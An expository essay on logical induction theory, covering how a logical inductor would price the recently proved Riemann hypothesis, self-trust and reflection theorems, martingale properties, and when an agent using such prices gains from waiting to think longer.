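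On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that its theorem matches the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and several proof checkers had accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that all 175,187 modules compile and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

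Garrabrant and colleagues compare a deductive process to a community of mathematicians with a database of machine-checked proofs, and this example is close to that. Lean's axioms go beyond Peano arithmetic, so the relevant market is one whose deductive process outputs the sentences Lean has checked. The theory does not cover whether the formal sentence captures what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, because a deductive process outputs sentences without their meanings. Here, experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement.

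Once the deductive process publishes the hypothesis, its price must tend to 1, as for any proved sentence. The price can therefore be below 0.9 on only finitely many later days, but the theory does not give their number.

The logical induction criterion doesn't constrain prices on any finite number of days, so a sentence can have any price before its proof is published. For example, a logical inductor could price the Riemann hypothesis at 5 cents, or at 99 cents, on every day before the proof appears.

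The evidence that came before the proof does not change this. Claude, in *More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function*, proved, without assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that at least about two thirds of the zeros have real part ½ far enough out. The logical induction theorems don't specify how much this should raise one's confidence in the hypothesis, just as they don't for Zhang's bound and the twin prime conjecture. If full proofs regularly followed partial results of some recognisable kind, a trader could bet on one conjecture after another, and prices would eventually have to respond to such results. But this guarantee again applies to a list of conjectures, and it might take effect long after the conjecture in question had been settled.

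The theory gives more information about the hypothesis's finite instances. Let the nth sentence be "every non-trivial zero up to height 2ⁿ has real part ½", where a zero's height is its distance from the real axis. The hypothesis implies every sentence on this list, so they are all theorems, and a fast program can write them out. By provability induction, the market prices the nth one near 1 by day n, from some day onwards, although the time needed to check it directly grows exponentially with n. A week before Alpöge's announcement, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, quoted a project that had verified the claim in Lean up to height 10⁸, between the 26th and 27th sentences on the list. The build took more than 240,000 hours of processor time. The post called it an impressive feat of engineering but noted that the result had never been in doubt.

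Whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and when a proof will appear are separate questions. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, one week earlier, forecasters still expected the proof in 2035. A market can also price the sentence "the deductive process publishes the Riemann hypothesis by day m", since this is a claim about what a program will output. A logical inductor could have priced the hypothesis at 95 cents for years and this sentence at 1 cent until the day the proof appeared.

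## What a logical inductor believes about its own later beliefs

A market's prices are the output of a program, so the market can price sentences about its own prices, such as "φ will cost more than 70 cents on day 1,000". A reasoner deciding whether to think longer needs beliefs of this kind, because the decision depends on what it expects to believe afterward.

### Uncertain quantities

A later price is a number, whereas the market prices only sentences, which are true or false. Garrabrant and colleagues bridge the gap with logically uncertain variables. A logically uncertain variable is a formula that provably picks out exactly one number, which they take to lie between 0 and 1. The output of a given program can be such a variable, and so can the quantity that is 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. The expectation of X on day n is an average of n prices:

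Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")].

Suppose that on day 4 the market prices "X > 0" at $1, "X > 1/4" at 90 cents, "X > 1/2" at 60 cents and "X > 3/4" at 10 cents. The market's expectation of X is the average of these prices, 2.60/4 = 0.65. The thresholds get closer together each day.

The more familiar way to compute an expected value is to multiply each possible value by its probability and add up the results. This can give an impossible answer while the prices are still incoherent. A market might charge 90 cents for "X is between 0.5 and 0.75" and 90 cents for "X is between 0.75 and 1". Even with the lowest value in each range, the sum is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.125, although X cannot exceed 1. An average of prices always stays between 0 and 1.

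Expectations behave much like prices. The expectation of any one variable converges, and for lists that a fast program can write out, the expectation of a weighted sum approaches the weighted sum of the expectations. Let 1(φ) equal 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Every sentence in the formula for the expectation of 1(φ) is equivalent to φ, so as n grows, the expectation of 1(φₙ) on day n approaches the price of φₙ that day.

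### Sentences about today's price

Take a list of sentences φₙ that a fast program can generate, and let the nth sentence of a second list be "φₙ costs between 60 and 80 cents on day n". By the introspection theorem, the market comes to price the nth sentence of the second list correctly on day n. For large n, that sentence costs nearly a dollar if φₙ costs 70 cents, and almost nothing if φₙ costs 90 cents. No fast program can compute the day's prices in advance, but a trader's order formula can include the price of φₙ as a variable, so the trader can buy or sell the sentence about φₙ accordingly.

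The theorem gives no guarantee when the price of φₙ is within a small margin of 60 or 80 cents, although this margin can shrink to zero as n grows. Self-referential sentences make the margin necessary. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n tends to 80 cents. If it were below 79 cents on infinitely many days, χₙ would be true on those days, and a trader could keep buying true sentences for less than 79 cents each. If it were above 81 cents on infinitely many days, χₙ would be false on those days, and a trader could keep selling false sentences for more than 81 cents each.

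On each day, χₙ is true if its price is slightly below 80 cents and false otherwise. The unbiasedness theorem implies that the share of true sentences so far keeps returning to about 80 percent.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner, who asks how confident you are in the claim "At 10am tomorrow, you will be less than 80 percent confident in this claim." If you became sure that the claim was true, it would be false, and if you became sure that it was false, it would be true, so your confidence moves towards 80 percent.

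### Today's price is the expected later price

A deferral function f assigns to each day n a later day f(n). Some program must compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n), so f(n) may be n + 1, 2n or 2ⁿ. The time bound depends on f(n) rather than n because a fast program only has to recognise the later day when it arrives. No program can compute, for every sentence, how long its price takes to come within a chosen distance of its limit, so no deferral function can always pick out that day.

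Write p for the price of φₙ on day n and q for its price on day f(n). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

p ≈ Eₙ(q),

where ≈ means that the difference tends to 0 as n grows. They call this no expected net update. It is a special case of a theorem called expected future expectations, which makes the same claim about any uncertain quantity: today's expectation is approximately what one expects the later expectation to be.

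The equation holds because a trader could profit if it failed. Suppose φ costs 30 cents today, while the market's expectation of its later price is 40 cents. The trader buys φ for 30 cents and sells, for 40 cents, a bundle of shares that will pay whatever φ costs on the later day. On that day, the trader sells φ, which brings in exactly what it owes on the bundle, and keeps 10 cents. The formal proof works backwards from the later day. By introspection, the price of φₙ and the expectation of that price agree on day f(n). If prices reliably reach a level later, they cannot keep lagging behind it, so the price and the expectation must already agree on day n.

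If φ costs 30 cents today and will cost either 20 or 60 cents later, the market must assign a 25 percent probability to 60 cents, because 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30. It cannot assign all of its probability to later prices above 30 cents.

This constrains the average movement, not the most likely one. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that a forecaster can rationally consider a steady drift in one direction likely when the possible changes are skewed. For example, the sentence "the deductive process publishes a proof of this conjecture within ten days" might be priced at 10 cents. Tomorrow, the price will rise to a dollar if the proof appears and fall to 9 cents if it doesn't. If the proof has about a 1.1 percent chance of appearing tomorrow, the expected price is 10 cents. The reasoner is nearly 99 percent sure that the price will fall, yet the expected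 change is zero.

### Trust in a confident later self

A reasoner can expect no net change in its price for φ without believing that the later price carries any information. In the example with 20 and 60 cents, it might think that φ has a 30 percent chance of being true whichever price appears. Its expected later price would still be 30 cents, but it would regard the change as noise.

A stronger theorem, no expected net update under conditionals, excludes this. Let w be a weight between 0 and 1 that a fast rule computes continuously from the prices up to day f(n). Then

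Eₙ(1(φₙ) × w) ≈ Eₙ(q × w).

Let w be 1 when the later price is 60 cents and 0 when it is 20 cents. The right side is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. For the reasoner who expects noise, the left side is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. The two sides agree only if φ is 60 percent likely given that its price rises to 60 cents. The theorem also holds if 1(φₙ) is replaced by any uncertain quantity and q by the later expectation of that quantity.

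Self-trust concerns a later price above some threshold c. Let s be 0 if q is at most c, let it rise steadily to 1 as q goes from c to c + δ, and let it stay at 1 above that. Then, up to an error that vanishes as n grows,

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × s) ≥ c × Eₙ(s).

Roughly, if the reasoner learned that its later self would be more than 95 percent confident of φ, it would now be at least 95 percent confident too, even if φ had seemed unlikely. This reading comes from dividing both sides of the inequality by Eₙ(s), so it works only if Eₙ(s) does not shrink to zero. The inequality also limits how likely the reasoner can consider such a reversal. If it now gives φ a probability of 5 percent, the left side is at most about 0.05, so Eₙ(s) is at most about 0.05/0.95, or 5.3 percent.

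The gradual threshold is necessary because of self-referential sentences. Let φₙ be the sentence "my price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". Its price on day f(n) is extremely close to 50 cents, and on day n the reasoner considers it about equally likely that this price will be above or below 50 cents.

| Condition | Eₙ(1(φₙ) × s) | c × Eₙ(s) |
|---|---|---|
| sharp: s jumps from 0 to 1 at 50 cents | 0 | about 0.25 |
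| gradual: s rises from 0 at 50 cents to 1 at 51 | about 0 | about 0 |
| gradual: s rises from 0 at 48 cents to 1 at 49 | about 0.5 | about 0.48 |

The sharp condition holds exactly when φₙ is false, so the inequality fails. It should fail, because a reasoner told that its later price will be at least 50 cents can work out that φₙ is false. Garrabrant and colleagues count this as an advantage of the gradual version, because the reasoner generally trusts its later self but can still recognise that it would do better on a paradox if it knew the later price exactly.

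### The reflection principle

Philosophers had already proposed a requirement of this kind for ideal reasoners. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen introduced the reflection principle, which can be written

P(A | my probability for A at a later time t is x) = x.

Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a more general version, in which a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they think they may come to hold. He gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 50 percent chance of rain at 6pm, even though his own procedures would put the chance below 20 percent by 8am whatever data came in overnight. The evening forecast is faulty whether or not it rains. A reasoner that always conditions on evidence cannot make this mistake, because its present probability is a weighted average of its possible later ones.

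The standard objection to the reflection principle is the case of Ulysses, who expects that while he hears the Sirens he will believe that steering towards the rocks leads to happiness. He is surely right not to believe it now. Van Fraassen replies that opinions formed after a person loses control of their own reasoning do not count as theirs. Not everyone finds this reply sufficient. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, notes many apparent counterexamples to the principle. These also threaten the rule of conditioning on evidence, since both principles rest on Dutch book arguments that involve bets at different times. Spohn (2023) considers it well known that the reflection principle holds only under restrictions.

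A logical inductor's self-trust also depends on bets at different times, but the counterexamples weaken it less, because the theorems describe how its prices behave and are not general claims about how far a person should trust a later self. Something like the Sirens could still affect a logical inductor, since its prices may be badly distorted on any finite number of days, and it is not guaranteed to foresee this. The distortion cannot continue forever, because a trader would exploit the market.

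The conditional form of van Fraassen's reflection principle fails for some self-referential sentences. Let A be "my probability for A at time t will be below 50 percent". If the later probability is exactly 50 percent, A is false, so the probability of A given that fact is 0, not one half. To derive the conditional form, van Fraassen assumes a reasoner whose opinions about its own current opinions are entirely correct. No coherent reasoner can meet this assumption for A, because knowing its exact probability would tell it whether A is true. A logical inductor knows its own prices only approximately, and it satisfies only an approximate reflection principle.

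### Martingales

In probability theory, a martingale is a sequence of uncertain quantities in which the expected next value, given everything so far, is the present value. A gambler's winnings in a series of fair bets form a martingale, as do the probabilities of a reasoner who updates by Bayes' rule. The theorem called "no expected net update" shows that a logical inductor's probabilities approximately have the same property, measured by the inductor's own expectations.

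A logical inductor changes its beliefs without using Bayes' rule. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey held that a rational person may change their mind without conditioning on any proposition, a view he called radical probabilism. *Radical Probabilism* treats logical induction as one way to develop this view. It points out that the Dutch book argument for Bayes' rule assumes a bookie who knows how the person will update. A reasoner that cannot predict the results of its own computations need not have a rule that a bookie could know in advance. *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (Skyrms 2006) derives the martingale property from coherence over time, without assuming any model of how beliefs change.

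The property also links how far beliefs move to how much their uncertainty falls. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure the uncertainty in a probability p by p(1 − p), which is greatest at one half, and movement by the sum of the squared changes in p. They prove that, for a Bayesian, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

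| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement and the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75, are both 3/16. Augenblick and Rabin use this equality to test beliefs without knowing the right answer or the evidence. Over three thousand people who forecast geopolitical events moved their probabilities 20 percent more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified. Researchers can run similar tests on the probabilities that language models output.

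### Expecting to be more accurate

One goal that Garrabrant and colleagues list in their 2017 paper is that a good reasoner should expect its later beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than its present ones. None of the four theorems about later beliefs mentions accuracy, but the conditional one implies a result about it. The derivation below is not theirs.

Let t be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The error of a price is its squared distance from t.

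1. Since t is 0 or 1, t² = t, and today's squared error (t − p)² equals t − 2pt + p². Today's expectation of t is approximately p, so the expected error today is about p − 2p² + p² = p − p².
2. The later squared error (t − q)² equals t − 2tq + q². Its expectation today is about p − 2Eₙ(tq) + Eₙ(q²).
3. The weight in the conditional theorem may be the later price itself, since that is a continuous function of the prices. With w = q, the theorem gives Eₙ(tq) ≈ Eₙ(q²).
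4. The expected later error is therefore about p − Eₙ(q²).

The expected error falls by Eₙ(q²) − p². Since Eₙ(q) ≈ p, this is approximately Eₙ((q − p)²), the expected squared change in the price, which cannot be negative. A logical inductor therefore expects its later price to have a squared error no larger than today's, up to a discrepancy that tends to zero as n grows. Augenblick and Rabin call this expected squared change "movement".

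Suppose φ says that a far-off digit of pi is even. Its price today is 50 cents. By day f(n) the calculation will have finished, so q will be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Today's expected error is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The expected values of q and q² are both 0.5, so the expected later error is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The table adds less decisive cases.

| Price today | Possible later prices | Expected error today | Expected later error | Expected change in price |
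|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 for certain | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 or 0.70, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 (98.9%) or 1 (1.1%) | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0 |

The expected change in price is zero in every row, even where the reasoner expects to learn the answer for certain. A reasoner that expects to learn more expects its price to move, but not up or down on average. If it expected a net rise, it should already have raised the price.

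The result has several limitations. The theorems do not bound the discrepancy on any given day, so a reasoner on day 100 might expect its error to grow. If the expected movement shrinks towards zero as n grows, the discrepancy may exceed it. The expected error is also an average over what the reasoner currently considers possible, which may be a poor guide if its prices are still bad. Lower squared error does not always mean higher utility, so an agent must also consider whether a more accurate price would change its choice.

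The result also does not automatically extend from a later day to the limit, because no program can in general compute the limit price. *Logical Inductors that trust their limits* (Garrabrant, 2016) gives an example that modifies the standard algorithm to set all prices to 0 forever if the deductive process ever contradicts itself. Assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, this never happens. But the change allows Peano arithmetic to prove that every price has a limit, whether or not the axioms are consistent. The price of a simple tautology tends to 1, while each day's expectation of its limit price tends to the limit price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which is below 1. The reasoner therefore becomes practically certain of the tautology and still expects, on average, to be less certain of it in the limit. Garrabrant asked whether some logical inductor avoids this. A commenter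 proposed a construction, then found that a step in the proof was false and that the construction was probably broken.

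## Whether an expected-utility agent using these prices would wait and think

A logical inductor expects its later prices to be at least as accurate as today's, up to an error that vanishes with time. This does not settle whether an agent should wait for the later prices, because logical induction includes no decision rule, which would choose an action based on beliefs and utilities. Garrabrant and colleagues list this as a drawback of their algorithm, which does not "think about what to think about".

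Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that they would like a good reasoner to have, including one they call decision rationality. An algorithm with this property could concentrate on the sentences that matter for a particular decision and would spend only as much computation as it takes for the right choice to become clear. Their algorithm lacks the property because it is purely inductive, meaning that it improves its prices but does not choose what to work on. Their shorter 2017 paper omits decision rationality and lists only twelve properties, all of which logical inductors have.

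An agent that cannot direct the market's computation can still choose whether to act on today's prices or wait and act on a later day's.

### Choosing by today's prices

The simplest decision rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility at today's prices. On day n the agent lists its available actions, writes the utility of each as an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1, and compares the market's current expectations of these quantities. If an action has utility 1 when φ is true and 0 otherwise, its expected utility is close to the price of φ.

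This rule lets an agent act on sentences that nobody has proved. By contrast, FairBot, a program Levine describes, cooperates with another program only if it finds a proof, within a fixed budget, that the other will cooperate. If FairBot has proved neither of two statements, it treats them the same, even if one is almost certainly true and the other almost certainly false.

The rule compares only the actions on the list. If these are "take the bet" and "take the sure payment", the agent will do one or the other today, however much it expects to learn tomorrow. It can consider a delay only if the list also includes "wait until day f(n), then choose", whose utility is the payoff of whichever action the agent will choose on day f(n). Because a program computes the later prices and the agent's choice depends on them in a fixed way, the agent can write a formula for this utility today, although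 it cannot yet calculate the value.

The value of deliberation is the expectation of the waiting action minus the highest expectation among the actions available at once.

### A bet on a distant digit

Suppose that on day n the agent can take either a sure payment of 0.6 or a bet that pays 1 if the 2ⁿ-th digit of pi is even and nothing if it is odd. No fast method predicts the digit on day n, so the price of "even" is about 0.5. By day 2ⁿ, a fast program has had time to calculate the digit, and both offers will still be open.

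| Digit | Probability on day n | Payoff from acting now | Payoff from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0.5 | 0.6 (sure payment) | 1 (bet) |
| odd | 0.5 | 0.6 (sure payment) | 0.6 (sure payment) |
| Expected | | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The value of deliberation is 0.2 per decision. Over 1,000 such decisions, an agent that never considers waiting collects 600, and one that always waits collects about 800.

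A logically omniscient agent gains nothing by waiting, because it already knows the digit. It takes the better offer today and also averages 0.8 over many digits. The limited agent reaches the same average by waiting.

A logical inductor does come to value waiting at 0.8, as two applications of provability induction show.

1. On day 2ⁿ a fast program can calculate the digit and write out whichever of "even" and "odd" is true. The true sentences form a list of theorems, so their prices on day 2ⁿ tend to 1. For all large enough n, the agent's later choice is therefore correct.
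2. A correct choice pays 0.6 if the digit is odd and 1 if it is even, which is 0.6 + 0.4 × 1(even). For each large n, the claim that waiting pays this amount is a theorem about what certain programs output. A fast program can write out these claims long before anyone can check them, so by day n the market is nearly certain of the nth one.

The expectation of waiting on day n therefore approaches 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

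### Price changes that cannot change the choice

Now suppose that the bet pays 1 if the digit is even and 0.7 if it is odd, so that it beats the sure payment of 0.6 at every price from 0 to 1. An agent that waits will learn the digit, and the expected squared error of its price will fall from 0.25 to 0. But it will still take the bet, so the value of deliberation is zero. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) notes that a program can sometimes establish that one action dominates before it finishes computing a probability, because upper and lower bounds on the probability are enough.

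In the original bet, the agent's choice changes when the price of "even" crosses 0.6. Each row below gives two possible later prices whose average is today's price of 0.5.

| Possible later prices | Later choices | Value of waiting | Value of deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 or 0.55, equally likely | sure payment in both cases | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.30 or 0.70, equally likely | sure payment at 0.30, bet at 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
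| 0.40 (80%) or 0.90 (20%) | sure payment at 0.40, bet at 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | sure payment at 0, bet at 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the agent expects to learn something, but not enough to make waiting worthwhile. A decision-rational reasoner would stop computing once the price was clearly above or below 0.6.

*Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (2013) applies the same reasoning to an agent with a theorem prover. The agent's best action depends on whether some formula is true, and its unfinished proof search gives a probability that it is. When there are two actions, one is best above a threshold probability and the other below it. To value deliberation, the paper compares the best immediate action with a commitment to continue the search for a fixed number of steps, or until the prover finds a proof.

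### Why free waiting is worth at least as much in the long run

In the digit bet, the later price is certain to be close to 0 or 1. In most decisions, the later prices will be better than today's but still uncertain. Even then, the agent estimates that waiting is worth at least as much as acting now, up to an error that tends to zero. The derivation below uses only theorems from Garrabrant and colleagues, but the derivation itself is not theirs.

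Suppose on day n the agent has a fixed number k of actions, with payoffs U₁, …, Uₖ between 0 and 1. A fast program lists the decisions, and each has its own later day f(n), when the market's expectation of Uₐ is qₐ. On day f(n) the agent would like to take the action with the highest q. But a rule that always picks the highest q jumps between actions when their q values are nearly equal, and the theorems cover only rules that vary continuously with the prices.

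The agent therefore divides its stake among the actions that are nearly the best. Let M be the highest of the q's and δ a small margin. Action a gets the score

max(0, 1 − (M − qₐ)/δ),

and its weight wₐ is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. The best action always scores 1, so the sum is at least 1, and trading formulas permit division by such a quantity. For example, with a margin of 0.01 and q's of 0.700, 0.695 and 0.600, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. An action more than δ below the best gets no weight, so the weighted average of the q's is at least M − δ. The margin can shrink to zero as n grows, for instance as 1/n.

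Waiting then pays W = w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ. As before, ≈ means that the difference tends to zero as n grows.

1. The expectation of a sum approaches the sum of the expectations, so Eₙ(W) ≈ Eₙ(w₁U₁) + … + Eₙ(wₖUₖ).
2. The weights are continuous functions of the prices up to day f(n). By the theorem of no expected net update under conditionals, Eₙ(wₐUₐ) ≈ Eₙ(wₐqₐ) for each action. In other words, the agent expects the stake it will place on an action to earn what it will then estimate.
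3. Let b be any one of the actions. Since M is at least q_b, the sum w₁q₁ + … + wₖqₖ is at least q_b − δ in every consistent world. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if such an inequality between uncertain quantities holds in every consistent world, then the market's expectations on day n come to satisfy it. They call this expectation provability induction. It follows that Eₙ(w₁q₁) + … + Eₙ(wₖqₖ) is at least Eₙ(q_b) − δ, up to an error that vanishes.
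4. By the theorem of expected future expectations, Eₙ(q_b) ≈ Eₙ(U_b).
5. Putting these together, Eₙ(W) is at least Eₙ(U_b), up to an error that vanishes. This holds for every action b, including the one that looks best today.

In symbols,

lim inf [Eₙ(W) − max_b Eₙ(U_b)] ≥ 0.

If the gain from waiting stays above some fixed positive amount, as it does in the digit bet, the agent will wait in every such decision from some day on. If the gain is zero or shrinks towards zero, the error may lead the agent to act at once, but the loss it expects from doing so tends to zero.

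The inequality concerns what the agent expects, and its expectations could be wrong. But the earlier result, that average bias tends to zero when a fast program can settle each sentence before the next one arises, also holds for expectations. If the decisions come that far apart, the result applies to the payoff from waiting minus the payoff from acting at once, where an agent that acts at once divides its stake by the same gradual rule. The market's expectation of this difference is at least zero, up to an error that tends to zero, so the same is true of the average actual difference. Over a long run of such decisions, agents that wait do at least as well on average as agents that don't.

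### What the derivation assumes

Every step of the derivation concerns an endless list of decisions, and the theorems do not limit the errors on any particular day, so the derivation gives an agent no assurance about any single decision. In one example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a logical inductor sets every price to 0 on day 23. On that day even a sure payment of 0.6 would have an expectation of 0, because the expectation is an average of prices for sentences such as "0.6 is greater than 1/23". So would waiting, and the agent would have no reason to prefer any option over another.

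The payoffs must also stay the same while the agent waits. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms illustrates a failure of this condition with an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but he lights it early to check that it is dry, which uses it up. The digit bet would violate the condition in the same way if the prize lapsed as soon as anyone calculated the digit.

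The actions must also remain available. If the offer of a sure payment expires while the agent waits, the agent will have only the bet, which is worth 0.5. Extra actions that appear later do no harm, because the agent can ignore them. But the number of actions must not grow with n, because each action contributes an error and the theorems do not guarantee that the sum of a growing number of errors goes to zero.

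The case for waiting assumes that waiting is free. In the digit bet, the agent on day 10 has to wait until day 1,024, and on day 30 it has to wait more than a billion days. If waiting costs more than 0.2, in electricity or lost time, the agent does better to take the sure payment at once. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* subtracts the cost of computation when it compares acting now with acting later.

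| Change to the digit bet | Value of acting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| waiting costs 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| the sure payment expires | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| the prize and the sure payment both expire | 0.6 | 0 |
| the agent never chooses | 0.6 | 0 |

The less obvious danger, in the last row, is that the agent may never choose. On day f(n), it can apply the same inequality again to compare choosing that day with waiting longer. In the digit bet, it will know the digit by then, so waiting longer neither gains nor loses anything. An agent that settles ties in favour of waiting would postpone its choice every day and never receive a payment. Skyrms describes this as a kind of fallacy of composition, because each postponement is justified by itself but the strategy of always postponing is not. He concludes that an agent has to evaluate whole strategies for deliberating.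 One remedy is a deadline, with a fixed rule for what the agent does if it is still undecided. The derivation above covers only one delay, which ends in a choice on day f(n).

It also assumes that the agent will then choose by the stated rule and knows in advance that it will. Skyrms mentions a compulsive loser, who revises his beliefs correctly and then picks the act with the lowest expected utility. Someone who expects to do this should act now.

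### Payoffs that depend on the prices

The derivation still holds for some payoffs that depend on the market's own prices, but only because the agent divides its stake gradually. Consider again the sentence φₙ, "my price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". The agent considers the later price of φₙ about equally likely to fall just above or just below 50 cents. A bet pays 1 if φₙ is true, and the alternative is a sure payment of 0.5.

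Suppose that on day f(n) the agent takes the bet if the price is 50 cents or more and the sure payment otherwise. It then takes the bet exactly when φₙ is false, so the bet never pays. Its expected payoff from waiting is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.5 for acting today. If it instead shifts its stake gradually between the two actions, with a margin of one cent, it puts about half on each whichever side of 50 cents the price falls. It then earns 0.25 from the sure payment and an average of 0.25 from the bet, for a total of 0.5. The agent therefore loses nothing on average by waiting, as the derivation implies.

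Gradual weights do not handle payoffs that depend on the agent's choice or on someone's prediction of it. For example, *policy selection solves most problems* describes a case where an agent built on a logical inductor does better by choosing its policy before it can compute a certain digit. The derivation excludes such cases because it assumes each Uₐ is a number that does not depend on what the agent does.

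### Value without Bayes' rule

Good's theorem, that free evidence never lowers expected utility, assumes that the agent learns by conditioning on an observation. A logical inductor's prices change without observation or conditioning. Skyrms asks how much of the theorem still holds in such cases. His examples include a person who just thinks about a subject without observing anything, a case Good called "dynamic probability".

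The theorem still holds under one condition, which Skyrms calls M. In its simplest form, M is van Fraassen's reflection principle applied to a person's whole set of later probabilities at once. Skyrms interprets M as the person's belief that the coming change is a genuine learning experience.

His proof treats the value of the best act as a function of the person's probability. For the digit bet, this function is max(p, 0.6), which stays at 0.6 until the price p reaches 0.6 and then rises with it. The function is convex, meaning that its curve never bends downwards, so the average of its values at two points is never less than its value at their average. For example, its values at prices of 0 and 1 are 0.6 and 1, which average 0.8, while its value at 0.5 is only 0.6. By condition M, today's probability is the average of the possible later ones, so the person expects the later best act to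 look at least as good as today's does. Condition M also ensures that this later estimate is the payoff the person should expect now.

The theorems on logical inductors provide approximate versions of both consequences. The theorem of expected future expectations makes today's expectation the average of the later ones, and the conditional theorem ensures that the agent today expects to earn what it will later estimate. Skyrms can apply the convexity step directly because the person's probabilities are coherent, but a logical inductor's prices on a given day may violate the laws of probability. The derivation therefore uses expectation provability induction instead of coherence, which is one reason the result holds only in the long run.

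Skyrms also shows that condition M holds exactly when no bookie who knows only what the person knows can guarantee a profit by betting with them today and again tomorrow. This assumes the person thinks only finitely many sets of later probabilities are possible.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, also separates deliberation, which he calls pure thinking, from learning by observation. In his model, the agent has a probability for each act it might choose, its acts are evidence about the state of the world, and it learns more about the world by noticing which act it is leaning toward. But in the digit bet, an agent learns nothing about pi by noticing that it is inclined to bet, so what it gains by waiting must come from the computation.

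The philosopher James Joyce, following Skyrms, proposed that an agent should decide only when it is maximally informed. Huttegger says this is demanding for limited agents, because real deliberation uses time and other resources, but is a suitable idealisation for comparing theories of choice. An agent that uses a logical inductor would find the requirement hard to meet even if thinking longer had no downside, because it may never know whether an open conjecture will eventually be proved.

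### Letting one's later self decide

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) study the same question for experts in general, which may include a person's better-informed later self. They suggest that deferring to an expert means preferring, in any decision, to let the expert's probabilities determine the choice, a condition they call Value. An agent that is willing to wait defers to its later prices in this sense.

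One of their examples shows that it is not enough for today's expectation to equal the expected later one. In the digit bet, suppose the later price of "even" will be 0.2 if the digit is even and 0.8 if it is odd. Today's price is 0.5, the average of the two. But an agent that waited would choose wrongly either way, taking the sure payment if the digit was even and the bet if it was odd.

| Digit | Later price of "even" | Later choice | Payoff |
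|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0.2 | sure payment | 0.6 |
| odd | 0.8 | bet | 0 |
| Expected | 0.5 | | 0.3 |

Waiting would be worth 0.3, half the value of acting now. Such prices are consistent with the theorem of no expected net update, and only the conditional theorem rules them out, so the derivation needs step 2.

Dorst and colleagues also find that trust in an expert's probabilities for individual claims does not always imply Value. Suppose a person gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 to the three possible worlds. The expert has one of three sets of probabilities, depending on which world is actual.

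| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of a gamble | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
| The person's probabilities | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Expert's, if world 1 is actual | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Expert's, if world 2 is actual | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Expert's, if world 3 is actual | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The person trusts the expert, in that learning the expert was at least 80 percent confident of a claim would make the person at least 80 percent confident of it too. The same holds for every other threshold and for conditional probabilities. Yet the expert would accept the gamble in every world, and the person would do better to refuse it.

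Dorst and colleagues propose to fix this with a condition called Total Trust, which extends the requirement from claims to quantities. For any quantity, if the person learned that the expert's estimate was at least t, their own estimate would be at least t. They prove that Total Trust is equivalent to Value, and that both are equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Squared error is only one such measure, so a lower expected squared error for a single price is much weaker evidence that waiting is worthwhile than Total Trust would be.

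For logical inductors, the conditional theorem covers any uncertain quantity between 0 and 1, including a gamble's payoff rescaled to that range. It therefore gives an approximate form of Total Trust for later expectations. The best-known self-trust theorem concerns sentences, and on its own it might not rule out a case like the gamble.

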